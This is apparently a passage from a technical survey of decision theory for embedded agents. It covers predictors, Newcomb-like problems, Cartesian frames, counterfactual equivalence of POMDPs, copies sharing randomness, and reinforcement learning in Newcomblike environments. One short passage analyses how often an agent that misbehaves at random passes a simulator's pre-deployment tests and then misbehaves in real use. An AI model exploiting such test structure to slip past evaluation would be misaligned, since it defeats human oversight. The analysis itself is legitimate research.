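The set of all policies is only one that a comparison could range over. It includes policies that need more memory than the agent's world has room for, and it does not distinguish between two programs that follow the same policy. There are four reasons to doubt that it is the right set for an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts in.

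### Programs that follow the same policy

A predictor that reads code, as CliqueBot does, can treat two programs differently even if they always act alike. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), describe a harsher case. For any agent, there is an environment that recognises its code and gives it a reward of 0 at every step, but gives every other agent a reward of 1, including agents that always act the same way.

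One reply is that many predictors only run the agent's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability c, it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, whatever the opponent's code. Two such programs always cooperate with each other. Each may simulate the other simulating it, but the chain ends as soon as some copy cooperates outright, and every copy above that one then cooperates too. When ε is 0.1, a chain contains 10 copies on average. An environment that only runs the agent depends on the agent's code only through its policy, so comparing over policies is enough.

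One could also exclude the remaining environments on principle. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, informally call a decision problem *fair* if its outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem, though they admit that the idea is hard to make precise. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor penalises two-boxing however the participant arrives at it. But suppose someone keeps a copy of an agent called Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while other agents may win, which seems unfair to her. This unfairness matters for ranking agents but not for comparing environments. The copy behaves the same way whoever is playing, so the outcome depends only on the player's action and the game is an ordinary environment.

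Where neither reply applies, we have to compare programs, and a program may never produce an action. Cooper and colleagues leave the outcome undefined when programs fail to halt against each other. If three players each simulate the other two with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 0.1, that is 1.8, so the simulations can multiply forever. Also, no general algorithm can decide whether two programs follow the same policy, so we can't always tell whether a difference between programs is also a difference between policies.

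### Policies with no consistent outcome

Suppose a predictor must announce whether an agent will go left or right, and the announcement must be correct. The agent hears it before moving. A deterministic policy gives one response to each announcement, so there are four:

| Policy | Response to "left" | Response to "right" | Correct announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | Left | Left | "Left" |
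| Always right | Right | Right | "Right" |
| Conformist | Left | Right | Either |
| Contrarian | Right | Left | None |

The contrarian has no history in this environment, so the map from policies to histories is undefined for that policy. The conformist has two possible histories, and the predictor can choose between them. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor that shares its forecasts can steer an agent by choosing among the consistent ones, but that the agent's pattern of responses determines which forecasts are consistent.

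The simplest fix is to let the predictor stay silent when no announcement would be correct. Each policy must then include a response to silence. Once we also specify which announcement the conformist hears, every policy has an outcome.

Another repair is to have the predictor announce the probability x that the agent will go left. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent goes left after hearing x. The announcement is correct if f(x) = x, which makes x a *fixed point* of f. If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. The difference f(x) − x is zero or positive at x = 0 and zero or negative at x = 1, so it must be zero for some x from 0 to 1. For a contrarian who goes left with probability 1 − x, the correct announcement is 1/2.

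A contrarian who responds abruptly can still defeat the predictor. If the agent goes left whenever x is below 1/2 and right otherwise, then f only takes the values 0 and 1, and neither is a fixed point. But if the agent hears x with a small error, uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05, its probability of going left is continuous in x. For x between 0.45 and 0.55, that probability is (0.55 − x)/0.1, so 1/2 is again a fixed point.

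With more than two actions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem plays the same role. Kakutani's theorem extends it to agents that may use any mixture of their best responses when they are indifferent. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant suggests limiting agents to continuous or Kakutani responses so that players can know each other's probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles, which apply a similar idea to programs that reason about one another.

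Continuity guarantees that a correct announcement exists, but there may be more than one. Suppose an agent draws three samples from the announced odds and goes with the majority, so that f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. A predictor that announces the highest correct number makes this agent always go left, and one that announces the lowest makes it always go right. Both predictors are perfect, and their environments agree on every policy with only one fixed point. To compare such environments, we have to know how each predictor chooses among correct announcements.

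The environment can also be discontinuous even when the agent's responses are continuous. Suppose the agent goes left with probability x + c, cut off at 0 and 1, when the predictor announces x. The only correct announcement is 1 if c is slightly positive and 0 if c is slightly negative. The agent's behaviour therefore jumps from always right to always left as c increases through zero, whatever rule the predictor uses. A comparison that tests a grid of policies and assumes gradual change between them would be unsafe here.

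### Agents too small for most policies

An agent that is smaller than its world can run only some policies. Stuart Russell's 1995 theory of *bounded optimality* defines the best agent as the best program for a given machine. Orseau and Ring explain how the machine determines the set of policies. At each step the program runs for a fixed time, such as 0.01 seconds, and the machine takes a default action if the program hasn't produced one. Every program therefore has a policy, even one that never halts.

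Russell's machine is still outside the environment. Orseau and Ring first move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can then rewrite both, and then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. The agent no longer has separate actions and observations. All that remains is the content of its part of the world at each step, $\pi_1,\pi_2,\ldots$, and the environment ρ gives the probability of each new content given the earlier ones. The value of a sequence so far is

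$$V(\pi_{1:t-1})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{1:t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr],$$

where u measures how good a sequence is and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ of at most $\tilde l$ bits with the highest value. The limit applies only to the start, because afterwards the environment determines how large the agent becomes. In their illustration, the world is a grid of cells like Conway's Game of Life, and the agent is a square pattern that must protect a "heart" from patterns drifting in from outside.

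This suggests comparing environments over a finite set of initial programs. Two environments are equivalent if every initial program of at most $\tilde l$ bits leads to the same distribution over what follows.

Environments that are distinguishable under the full set of policies can be equivalent under a smaller set. Suppose a machine shows nothing for 100 pulls of its left or right lever, then pays out if the pulls match a secret code. A second machine never pays. Some policy enters the code, so the machines are not equivalent under all policies. Now restrict the policies to deterministic programs of at most 50 bits. There are 2⁵¹ − 1 such programs, each producing a single sequence of 100 pulls, and 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes. For all but about one code in 500 trillion, none of these programs enters the code, so the machines are equivalent under this smaller set. If the code were written on the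 machine, a short program could copy it, so equivalence depends on both the agent's size and the help its environment provides.

This changes if programs can use randomness. A short program that tosses a coin before each pull enters the code with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Its policy is fully mixing, so by the four-test theorem it separates any two ordinary environments that differ, although in practice it would never find the code.

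When the environment depends on the agent's policy, a comparison that includes some randomized policies may still miss differences between environments. Suppose an agent can toss one fair coin per decision, so that its probability of one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is 0, 1/2 or 1. The one-run and majority-of-three predictors agree only at these values, so they are equivalent for this agent. Its best policy against both is to one-box every time, for a reward of 10. With three tosses per decision, it could one-box with probability 7/8, which would earn about 10.2 on average against the majority-of-three predictor and about 9.4 against the one-run predictor.

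Merging the two predictors doesn't harm the one-coin agent, which couldn't have exploited the difference between them, but it does if the agent later gets better hardware. Russell's set is defined for a fixed machine. Orseau and Ring's comparison allows for growth, because it follows each initial program through any changes the environment makes to it.

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's definition relies on a super-intelligent designer who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it, which an embedded agent can't do. This is a strong objection to a theory of how an agent should reason, but a weaker one to a method for comparing environments, because the person comparing them often does choose the program from outside. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that write the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice, and add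 that the programmers are also part of the environment.

### Agents that know their own policy

To compare policies, an agent has to evaluate some that it won't follow. This is hard for an agent that can reason about its own code. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible.

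Suppose the agent knows its own source code and that of its universe, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to some amount and taking the $10 leads to a smaller amount. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof, contrary to what we would expect.

Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument has three steps:

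1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. P is then true. Its first half is true because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5. Its second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. The agent can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement. The agent therefore proves P and takes the $5.

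The agent could instead search for short proofs first and act on whatever it learns about the two bills. In this universe it would take the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But in a universe that behaves the same way and is harder to predict, the correct proof would be longer, while the spurious one would stay about the same length.

An agent that is uncertain about its own behaviour can still choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and a cosmic ray very occasionally makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise do. An agent that has been hit needs a $1,000 check-up. If the agent takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, and it evaluates actions by conditioning on them, it expects to lose $900 by taking the $100. It therefore takes the $1, which keeps its expectation accurate.

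Demski and Garrabrant consider making the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't foresee, so that it learns from experience. This works in many cases but can mislead when something in the environment predicts the agent. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not object to an agent that steals only as a rare experiment, but would object to one that steals habitually. Such experiments measure only an action's value under the current policy.

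The definition of equivalence avoids much of this because it doesn't require the agent to make the comparison. An outsider can run one program in the five-and-ten problem, then another, and see that the second gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant accept that the problem looks easy from outside, but they argue that plugging in different agents presupposes a world already divided into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. The hole may also be hard to find when the agent's code runs in several places. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to learn from observation and experiment what would happen if every copy gave a different output.

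### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames makes the division between agent and environment an explicit choice. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of environments, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of an option and an environment. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment, and a world in each cell.

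An agent's options can be policies rather than single actions. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four rules for the third (play 0, play 1, copy Zoe's digit or reverse it), so he has eight policies, which are the rows of the matrix. Zoe is his environment, and her four policies (play 0, play 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it) are the columns.

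Two columns are equivalent if they have the same world in every row, and likewise for rows. Keeping only one of each set of equivalent rows and columns gives the *biextensional collapse* of the frame. Two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same apart from the names of the rows and columns. If the rows are policies and each cell records the resulting history, equivalent columns are environments that give every policy the same history.

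Whether two columns are identical depends on which rows the table includes. In the full table, Zoe's four columns all differ. If Yosef commits to starting with 0, that removes half the rows. Zoe's copying then becomes identical to playing 0, and her reversing to playing 1, so the four environments reduce to two even though Zoe hasn't changed.

It also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Garrabrant and colleagues describe someone who can ask for chocolate or not:

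| | Only oranges | Only apples | Oranges and chocolate | Apples and chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | Orange | Apple | Chocolate | Chocolate |
| Don't ask | Orange | Apple | Orange | Apple |

No two columns match. If we record only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, the first two columns become identical, and so do the last two.

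The same rule applies to programs. If the rows are programs, two programs that follow the same policy are duplicates unless some environment in the table treats them differently or the worlds record which program ran. *Biextensional Equivalence* has a similar example, in which an agent chooses whether to go for a walk and which colour to think about. The colour affects the table only if the worlds include the agent's thoughts. Garrabrant writes there that he wants to be less realist about possible agents and environments and to focus on differences between worlds, because there is no one true way to divide a world into agent and environment. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* similarly describes the boundary between agent and environment as a feature of our models, not of reality, and warns that moving it can change the set of actions.

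### Newcomb's problem as a table

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce their tables with Newcomb's problem, using the contents of the opaque box as the columns:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is perfect, nobody one-boxes and finds the opaque box empty, and nobody two-boxes and finds it full. A frame must have a possible world in every cell, so the box's contents can't vary independently of the agent's choice. This rules out the table in which two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column.

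We can use the predictor's accuracy for the columns instead:

| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

The second table contains the same four worlds, but no relabelling turns one table into the other, since neither row of the second table is better in both columns. For a perfect predictor, we delete the right-hand column, which leaves the environment with a single option, and the participant determines what is in the box. For a predictor that is right 99% of the time whatever the participant does, the columns have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the rows are worth $990,000 and $11,000 on average. We added these probabilities ourselves, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding probabilities to the theory for future work.

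A causal decision theorist would defend the first table, because the box is already full or empty when the participant chooses. That defence requires worlds in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator gives the wrong answer to a sum while the laws of arithmetic stay the same. The causal theorist can reply that choosing requires us to imagine such cases. The dispute is then about which worlds belong in W, which can't be settled from the table alone.

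Sometimes the contents of the boxes are a legitimate choice of columns. In the earlier problem with two rooms, the predictor fills both opaque boxes according to what the participant would do in room A. If the participant is deciding only what to do in room B, their behaviour in room A is part of the environment. All four combinations of action and contents are then possible, and two-boxing in room B is better in both columns. Garrabrant and colleagues call this move *externalising*, because it transfers part of the agent's choice to the environment.

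Frames also explain the trouble with the contrarian. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent *observes* a fact if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches the first when the fact holds and the second when it doesn't. It *controls* a fact if it has an option that guarantees it and another that prevents it. Garrabrant proves that if there is at least one environment, no agent can observe a fact it controls. An agent that could observe whether it will go left would have the option to go right if so and left if not, and no world fits that option. So a predictor can't make always-correct announcements to an agent that is free to go either way and to respond to the announcement however it likes.

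### Choosing a range

If two environments are equivalent over a set of policies, they are also equivalent over any subset of it. A proof that two environments are the same should therefore use the largest set of policies on which both are defined. One policy on which they differ is enough to show that the difference matters to a particular agent, provided the agent could run that policy.

| Range | Main advantage | Main drawback |
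|---|---|---|
| All policies | The result holds for agents nobody has built yet | Some policies may have no outcome, or several |
| Realisable policies | It matches what a particular agent could experience | An upgrade can separate environments that it merges |
| Programs | It covers predictors that inspect code | Some programs never halt |
| Options of a chosen frame | It shows where the boundary lies and what the agent controls | A different boundary can give a different answer |

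When the agent is unknown and every policy has a definite outcome, the comparison should by default cover all policies. If some policies have no definite outcome, the first step is to check that both environments are defined for the same policies. For example, a predictor that announces its forecasts and one that keeps them secret may give the same payoffs to every policy they can both handle, but only the secret one can handle a contrarian policy, which does the opposite of any forecast it sees.

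When the agent is known, a smaller set of policies is usually more informative. A company that wants to know whether its self-driving cars will fare equally well in two towns needs to compare the towns only under the driving policies its cars can run. But if other drivers respond to the car model's reputation, the comparison should range over policies for the whole fleet, because changing one car's policy would not reveal how the towns differ.

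If no limit on the set of policies can be justified, a modeller can do without the set, as Wyeth and Hutter do by using a single distribution over both the agent's actions and its observations.

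## When the agent is run more than once in the same environment

When a predictor simulates an agent, the agent runs at least twice, once in the simulation and once for real. If the predictor also copies the agent's surroundings, the same hidden chance events may determine what the agent observes in both runs. Equivalence under all policies compares environments by the histories of single runs, so it doesn't cover such pairs of runs.

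### Two agents in one environment

Armstrong's stronger relation, in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, covers repeated runs in the same environment. To explain what it means for several agents to share an environment, he imagines that the environment draws the outcomes of all its chance events before play begins. For a game of m turns, it draws a starting state. For each turn, it also draws a next state for every combination of state and action, and an observation for every state. Armstrong calls the complete list of draws an *environment policy*. A single agent can't tell whether the environment made the draws in advance or makes each one when needed.

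Agents share an environment if they face the same list. Two of them that are in the same state on the same turn and take the same action therefore move to the same next state. Environments μ and ν are *counterfactually equivalent* if, for any policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and histories $h_1,\dots,h_n$,

$$\sum_{e}\mu(e)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\mu(h_i\mid e,\pi_i)=\sum_{e'}\nu(e')\prod_{i=1}^{n}\nu(h_i\mid e',\pi_i),$$

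where e ranges over the lists for μ and e′ over the lists for ν. Each side is the probability that n agents sharing an environment see those n histories. With n = 1, the condition is equivalence under all policies, so counterfactual equivalence is at least as strict. The product assumes that the agents randomise independently of each other.

In Armstrong's example, the agent chooses once between two actions, each of which leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. We can picture a machine with a left and a right lever that shows 0 or 1 when the player pulls a lever. One version tosses a separate coin for each lever. The other tosses one coin and shows its result whichever lever the player pulls.

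| What the left lever would show | What the right lever would show | Two coins | One coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

A single player sees only one lever's result, which is 0 half the time on either machine, so the machines are equivalent under all policies. But if two players share a machine and pull different levers, the left player sees 0 while the right player sees 1 with probability 1/4 on the two-coin machine and never on the one-coin machine.

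### A payoff that depends on two runs

Armstrong's analysis ends with the joint probabilities, but a reward can depend on them. Suppose a larger machine contains one of these two machines and a simulator. The simulator runs a copy of the player on the same coins, and pays $1 if the player and the copy pull different levers and see the same result. When they pull different levers, their results match with probability 1/2 on the two-coin machine and 1 on the one-coin machine.

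If the player pulls left with probability p and the copy chooses independently, they pull different levers with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, the player earns p(1 − p) dollars with two coins and 2p(1 − p) dollars with one. At p = 1/2, these averages are 25 cents and 50 cents, so if a game costs 35 cents, only the one-coin version is worth playing. A player who always pulls the same lever earns nothing from either version.

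Equivalence under all policies can therefore be lost when the environments are built into a larger world that contains a simulator. It survives if the simulated copy shares no chance events with the agent. If the simulator reruns the environment with fresh draws, the probability that the agent sees history h and the copy sees h′ is the product $\mu^{\pi}(h)\,\mu^{\pi}(h')$, and equivalence makes each factor the same in ν. The argument works for any number of copies. It also works if the agent and its copies share a random seed that is independent of the environment's draws, because every run follows a deterministic policy for each value of the seed, so we can apply the product rule and then average over seeds.

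Both versions of the argument assume that the simulator's payments depend only on the histories. If the simulator could look inside the machine, it could count the coins directly.

Copies can also share some draws and not others. Suppose two machines each have one lever. The first tosses its coin when someone switches it on, and the second tosses its coin when the player pulls the lever. These machines are counterfactually equivalent, because Armstrong's agents share every draw. But suppose the simulator saves the machine's state just after someone switches it on, then reloads that state for the copy with new random numbers. The copy's result then always matches the player's on the first machine, but only half the time on the second. To compare environments that contain a simulator, we therefore need to know which draws the copies share.

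### What the odds leave open

We can't learn from records of single runs how the results of different actions are correlated. Researchers in causal inference study this problem using *structural causal models*, which specify how hidden noise determines each outcome. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) explains that such a model determines the probability of an outcome before and after an intervention, and also the joint probability of the two outcomes when the noise is the same.

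A model of one step gives a probability to each possible rule that assigns a next state to every state and action. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives the number of such rules as $|S|^{|S|\times|A|}$, for |S| states and |A| actions. Armstrong's two-coin example has five states (the start and four outcomes) and two actions, so there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules. Its table of transition probabilities has only 50 entries, so many different distributions over the rules produce the same table.

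*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines counterfactual equivalence using a *twin* model, which contains two copies of the original that share the same noise. Two models are counterfactually equivalent if their twins agree under every intervention. Models that agree under every intervention in a single copy may not be counterfactually equivalent, even if they have the same causal mechanism.

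Armstrong's definition gives a definite answer because it multiplies the probabilities of all the draws. This makes the draws for different actions independent, so they can be correlated only through a hidden state that the agents share. The definition therefore compares two POMDPs as written. Someone who has only records of single runs has no grounds for choosing the two-coin machine over the one-coin machine.

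We can still ask what range of answers the probabilities allow. In an example from Lally and colleagues, a process moved from one state to an outcome that had probability 0.4. We want to know what would have happened if it had been in a second state instead. The second state leads to outcome A with probability 0.4 and outcome B with probability 0.6. Given only these probabilities, the counterfactual probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1.

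They add two assumptions to narrow the range. *Monotonicity* means, in part, that an outcome that was possible but didn't happen can't become more likely in the counterfactual case. Both A and B were possible from the first state, so neither can become more likely, and because their probabilities must add up to 1, they stay at exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The widely used Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65. Under *counterfactual stability*, the outcome changes only if the alternative has become more likely relative to the observed one.

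These assumptions express intuitions about what is plausible, and their implications for the lever machines can depend heavily on how the outcomes are labelled. If the displays "0 after left" and "0 after right" count as the same outcome, stability implies that the levers always match, because both outcomes are equally likely under either lever. This picks out the one-coin machine. Armstrong instead treats the four outcomes as four different states. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) notes that when two actions have no outcomes in common, both assumptions hold automatically and the range depends only on the odds for each action. With Armstrong's labelling, after a 0 on the left lever, the probability that the right lever would have shown 0 could therefore be anything from 0 to 1.

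### Moving all the chance to the start

Armstrong proves that for any POMDP and any finite number of turns, there is a counterfactually equivalent POMDP in which only the starting state is random. Each state of the new environment consists of a state of the original, a complete list of draws and the turn number. The new environment picks a list at the start, with the probability that the original gives it. After each action, it looks up the next state in the list and adds one to the turn number.

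An agent that starts with a given list sees the same things in the new environment as in the original, whatever actions it takes. Each list also has the same probability in both environments, so any group of agents has the same joint distribution over histories in both.

The construction produces a huge number of states. The two-coin example has 5 possible starting states and 5¹⁰ ways to settle the transitions, which makes 48,828,125 lists. Combining these with the 5 original states and 2 turn numbers gives 488,281,250 states. Only four of the lists have positive probability, and Armstrong builds an equivalent version by hand with 8 states: four starting states and four outcomes. For a two-turn game with the same five states and two actions, the general construction would need about 7 quadrillion states. The number keeps growing with the length of the game, so the construction gives no finite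 version of a game of unlimited length.

We can also use the deterministic version to test for counterfactual equivalence. Armstrong puts two starting states in the same group if they would produce the same history as each other under every deterministic policy. Armstrong then proves that each group has the same probability in every counterfactually equivalent deterministic version. The converse also holds, because the group probabilities determine how likely any set of agents is to see any combination of histories. The two-coin machine has four groups with probability 1/4 each, corresponding to the rows of the table above, and the one-coin machine has two groups with probability 1/2 each.

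*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) uses a different construction, which puts an infinite sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 into the starting state. Each step uses the next number in the sequence to determine the next state. This gives the correct distribution over single runs of any length, but it requires infinitely many states and doesn't always preserve counterfactual equivalence.

Suppose we apply it to the two-coin machine, and each lever shows 0 if the random number is at most 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Both levers use the same number, so they always match, which gives us the one-coin machine. We could keep the levers independent by making the right lever show 0 for numbers from 0 to 1/4 and from 1/2 to 3/4. Ng and Jordan point out that a POMDP can have many such rules and leave the choice to the user.

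They use the construction to evaluate many policies on the same random draws. Both rules give each policy the correct average. But if the agent is rewarded for a 1, the policies "always left" and "always right" tie on every draw under the first rule and on only half of the draws under the second. Using these ties to judge how often one policy would have beaten the other would therefore measure a property of the rule.

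### Copies that share the agent's own randomness

Copies of the agent can also share the randomness in its choices. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an *adversarial offer*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy.

In a version from Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, the seller makes her prediction by running a copy of the buyer. If the copy takes a box, she puts $3 in the other one. If it takes neither, she puts $3 in one of them at random. The buyer's average profit depends on whether the copy's random choices are independent of the buyer's:

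| Buyer's policy | Copy randomises independently | Copy gets the same random result |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy the same box | −$1 | −$1 |
| Toss a coin to choose a box | $0.50 | −$1 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 |

With independent coins, the buyer and the copy choose different boxes half the time, so the buyer makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. With a shared coin, they always choose the same box, which is always empty. The buyer should toss a coin in the first case and buy nothing in the second. Tossing a coin is the same policy in both cases but gives different average profits, so the description of the environment has to include how the copies' tosses are related.

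The copy's choice can be partly correlated with the buyer's. Suppose the copy shares the buyer's coin with probability s and otherwise tosses its own. They choose the same box with probability (1 + s)/2, and the buyer makes 0.50 − 1.50s dollars on average. Tossing a coin is better than buying nothing only if s is less than 1/3.

Cooper and colleagues use this example in a study of causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects while holding fixed everything the action can't influence. They ask whether an agent that follows this theory would follow the best policy if it thought it might be the simulated copy. When every prediction comes from exact copies that randomise independently, the best policy is always one that such an agent would be willing to keep following. In the adversarial offer, that policy is to toss a coin.

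This fails when the copies share their randomness. The best policy is then to buy nothing, but an agent that expects to follow it will buy a box if it thinks it has any chance of being the real buyer. If it is the real buyer, the copy bought nothing, so one box at random contains $3 and buying either is worth $0.50 on average. If it is the copy, its choice makes no difference, because it expects the real buyer to buy nothing. Cooper and colleagues conclude that their results require copies to randomise independently.

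One could object that nobody could set up such an offer. Neal notes that the buyer regrets any decision as soon as they make it, and asks whether an argument that a similar problem can't be realised would also rule out this one. The objection is weaker for software, which is easier to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that the seller can profit from predictions only slightly better than chance if she reduces the prize. If she is right 55% of the time and fills only the box she expects the buyer to leave, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 gives her a profit and still attracts a causal decision theorist who considers both boxes equally likely to be full.

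A program needs randomness from outside its own code to be safe from a seller who runs copies of it, because she would copy a stored seed along with the code. Even an unpredictable coin doesn't help against another seller Oesterheld and Conitzer consider, who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will randomise.

Sharing randomness can also be useful. In their work on program equilibria, Cooper and colleagues give three programs a shared random sequence, so that all the simulations at a given depth stop together. This prevents the runaway simulations that can otherwise occur among the three. If the probability of stopping is 0.1 at each level, the simulations go 9 levels deep on average and are certain to end eventually.

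Anyone who tests an agent before using it also has to decide which runs should share randomness. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models a simulator that may test an agent several times, in situations the agent can't distinguish from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well in every test. Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability 0.1 whenever it acts, and the simulator tests it five times:

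- If every run has its own random seed, the agent passes all five tests with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The chance that it passes and then misbehaves in its first real task is about 6%.
- If the tests all use one seed and the real task uses another, it passes with probability 0.9, and the chance that it passes and then misbehaves is 9%. The four extra tests add nothing, because they repeat the first.
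- If the real task uses the same seed as the tests, an agent that passes never misbehaves in that task.

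## What reinforcement learning converges to when the environment reads the policy

In the Newcomb bandit, policies that one-box more often earn more, so an agent that could look up every policy's average reward would always one-box. Most reinforcement learning algorithms can't do this. They estimate the value of each action instead, and two-boxing always has the higher value.

### How a value-based learner works

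Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners. Such a learner keeps a table with an entry Q(a | s) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the discounted reward that follows from taking that action. On each turn the learner uses the table to choose an action, observes the reward and the next state, and adjusts the entry for the action it took. In *Q-learning*, the adjustment is

$$Q_{t+1}(a_t\mid s_t)=(1-\alpha_t)\,Q_t(a_t\mid s_t)+\alpha_t\Bigl(r_t+\gamma\max_a Q_t(a\mid s_{t+1})\Bigr),$$

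where $\alpha_t$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. For example, if the entry for two-boxing is 5, the reward is 15, the learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0, the new entry is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. Two other common methods, SARSA and Expected SARSA, differ only in how they estimate the value of the next state, so all three are the same in a bandit with a discount factor of 0.

The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions. An *ε-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of the others. A *softmax* learner chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(a\mid s)/\beta)$, where β is a *temperature*. If there are two actions and their entries differ by 1, softmax chooses the one with the higher entry 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99.99% of the time at 0.1. Bell and colleagues usually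 let ε or β shrink to zero, so the learner explores less over time.

In an MDP, learning by switching to higher-valued actions works because of the Bellman optimality equation. Switching to a more valuable action in one state doesn't change the probabilities in other states, so it can't lower the policy's return. In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), the switch also changes the policy, and the environment may respond by changing the value of every action, so the learner's estimates can shift when it acts on them.

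### Ratifiable policies

If a learner settles on a policy, its estimates eventually describe how the environment responds to that policy. The learner will keep the policy only if no action has a higher estimated value than the ones the policy chooses. Bell and colleagues connect this to *ratificationism*, a view in philosophical decision theory. Roughly, ratificationists consider a decision irrational if, once the agent has made it, some other act has a higher expected utility than the one chosen. Here the policy is the decision, and the sampled action is the act.

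A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest value of all available actions, given how the environment responds to that policy. It is *weakly ratifiable* if all the actions it takes are equally valuable, even if some action it never takes would be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, since it takes only one action in each state.

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues makes two assumptions about the learner:

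- It is *greedy in the limit*, so the probability of taking an action whose entry is noticeably below the highest one goes to zero.
- Its estimates are *accurate in the limit*, so if its policy converges to π, its entries converge to the action values under π.

"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a learner is greedy in the limit, its value estimates converge to the true values, and its policy converges, then the limit policy is strongly ratifiable on every state the learner visits infinitely often. Suppose the limit π takes action a with positive probability in such a state, although action b is worth d more under π. The estimate for b eventually stays at least d/2 above the estimate for a, so a learner that is greedy in the limit must take a with a probability that goes to zero. This contradicts the assumption that π takes a with positive probability.

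Bell and colleagues also prove that Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA have accurate estimates in any continuous NDP if the learner uses a table and suitable learning rates and tries every action infinitely often. The main theorem also covers learners without a table, such as neural networks, if their estimates converge to the action values.

If the learner stops exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable. A learner that stops two-boxing early could therefore one-box forever. But some optimal policies are not even weakly ratifiable. In one example from Bell and colleagues, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. The first action is worth 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and the second is worth −100(p − 1/2)². The best policy has p = 0.505, but the first action is always worth 1 more than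 the second, so no learner that meets these conditions can converge to this policy.

### Ratifiable policies in five problems

In the Newcomb bandit, the only strongly ratifiable policy is always to two-box, which has the lowest average reward of all.

In Death in Damascus, the traveller does better to flee to Aleppo if Death expects them to stay, and to stay if Death expects them to flee. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to toss a coin, which is also the best policy. In an asymmetric version, a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability a, then going is worth 10 − 5a and staying is worth 10a. These are equal at a = 2/3, which is again the best policy.

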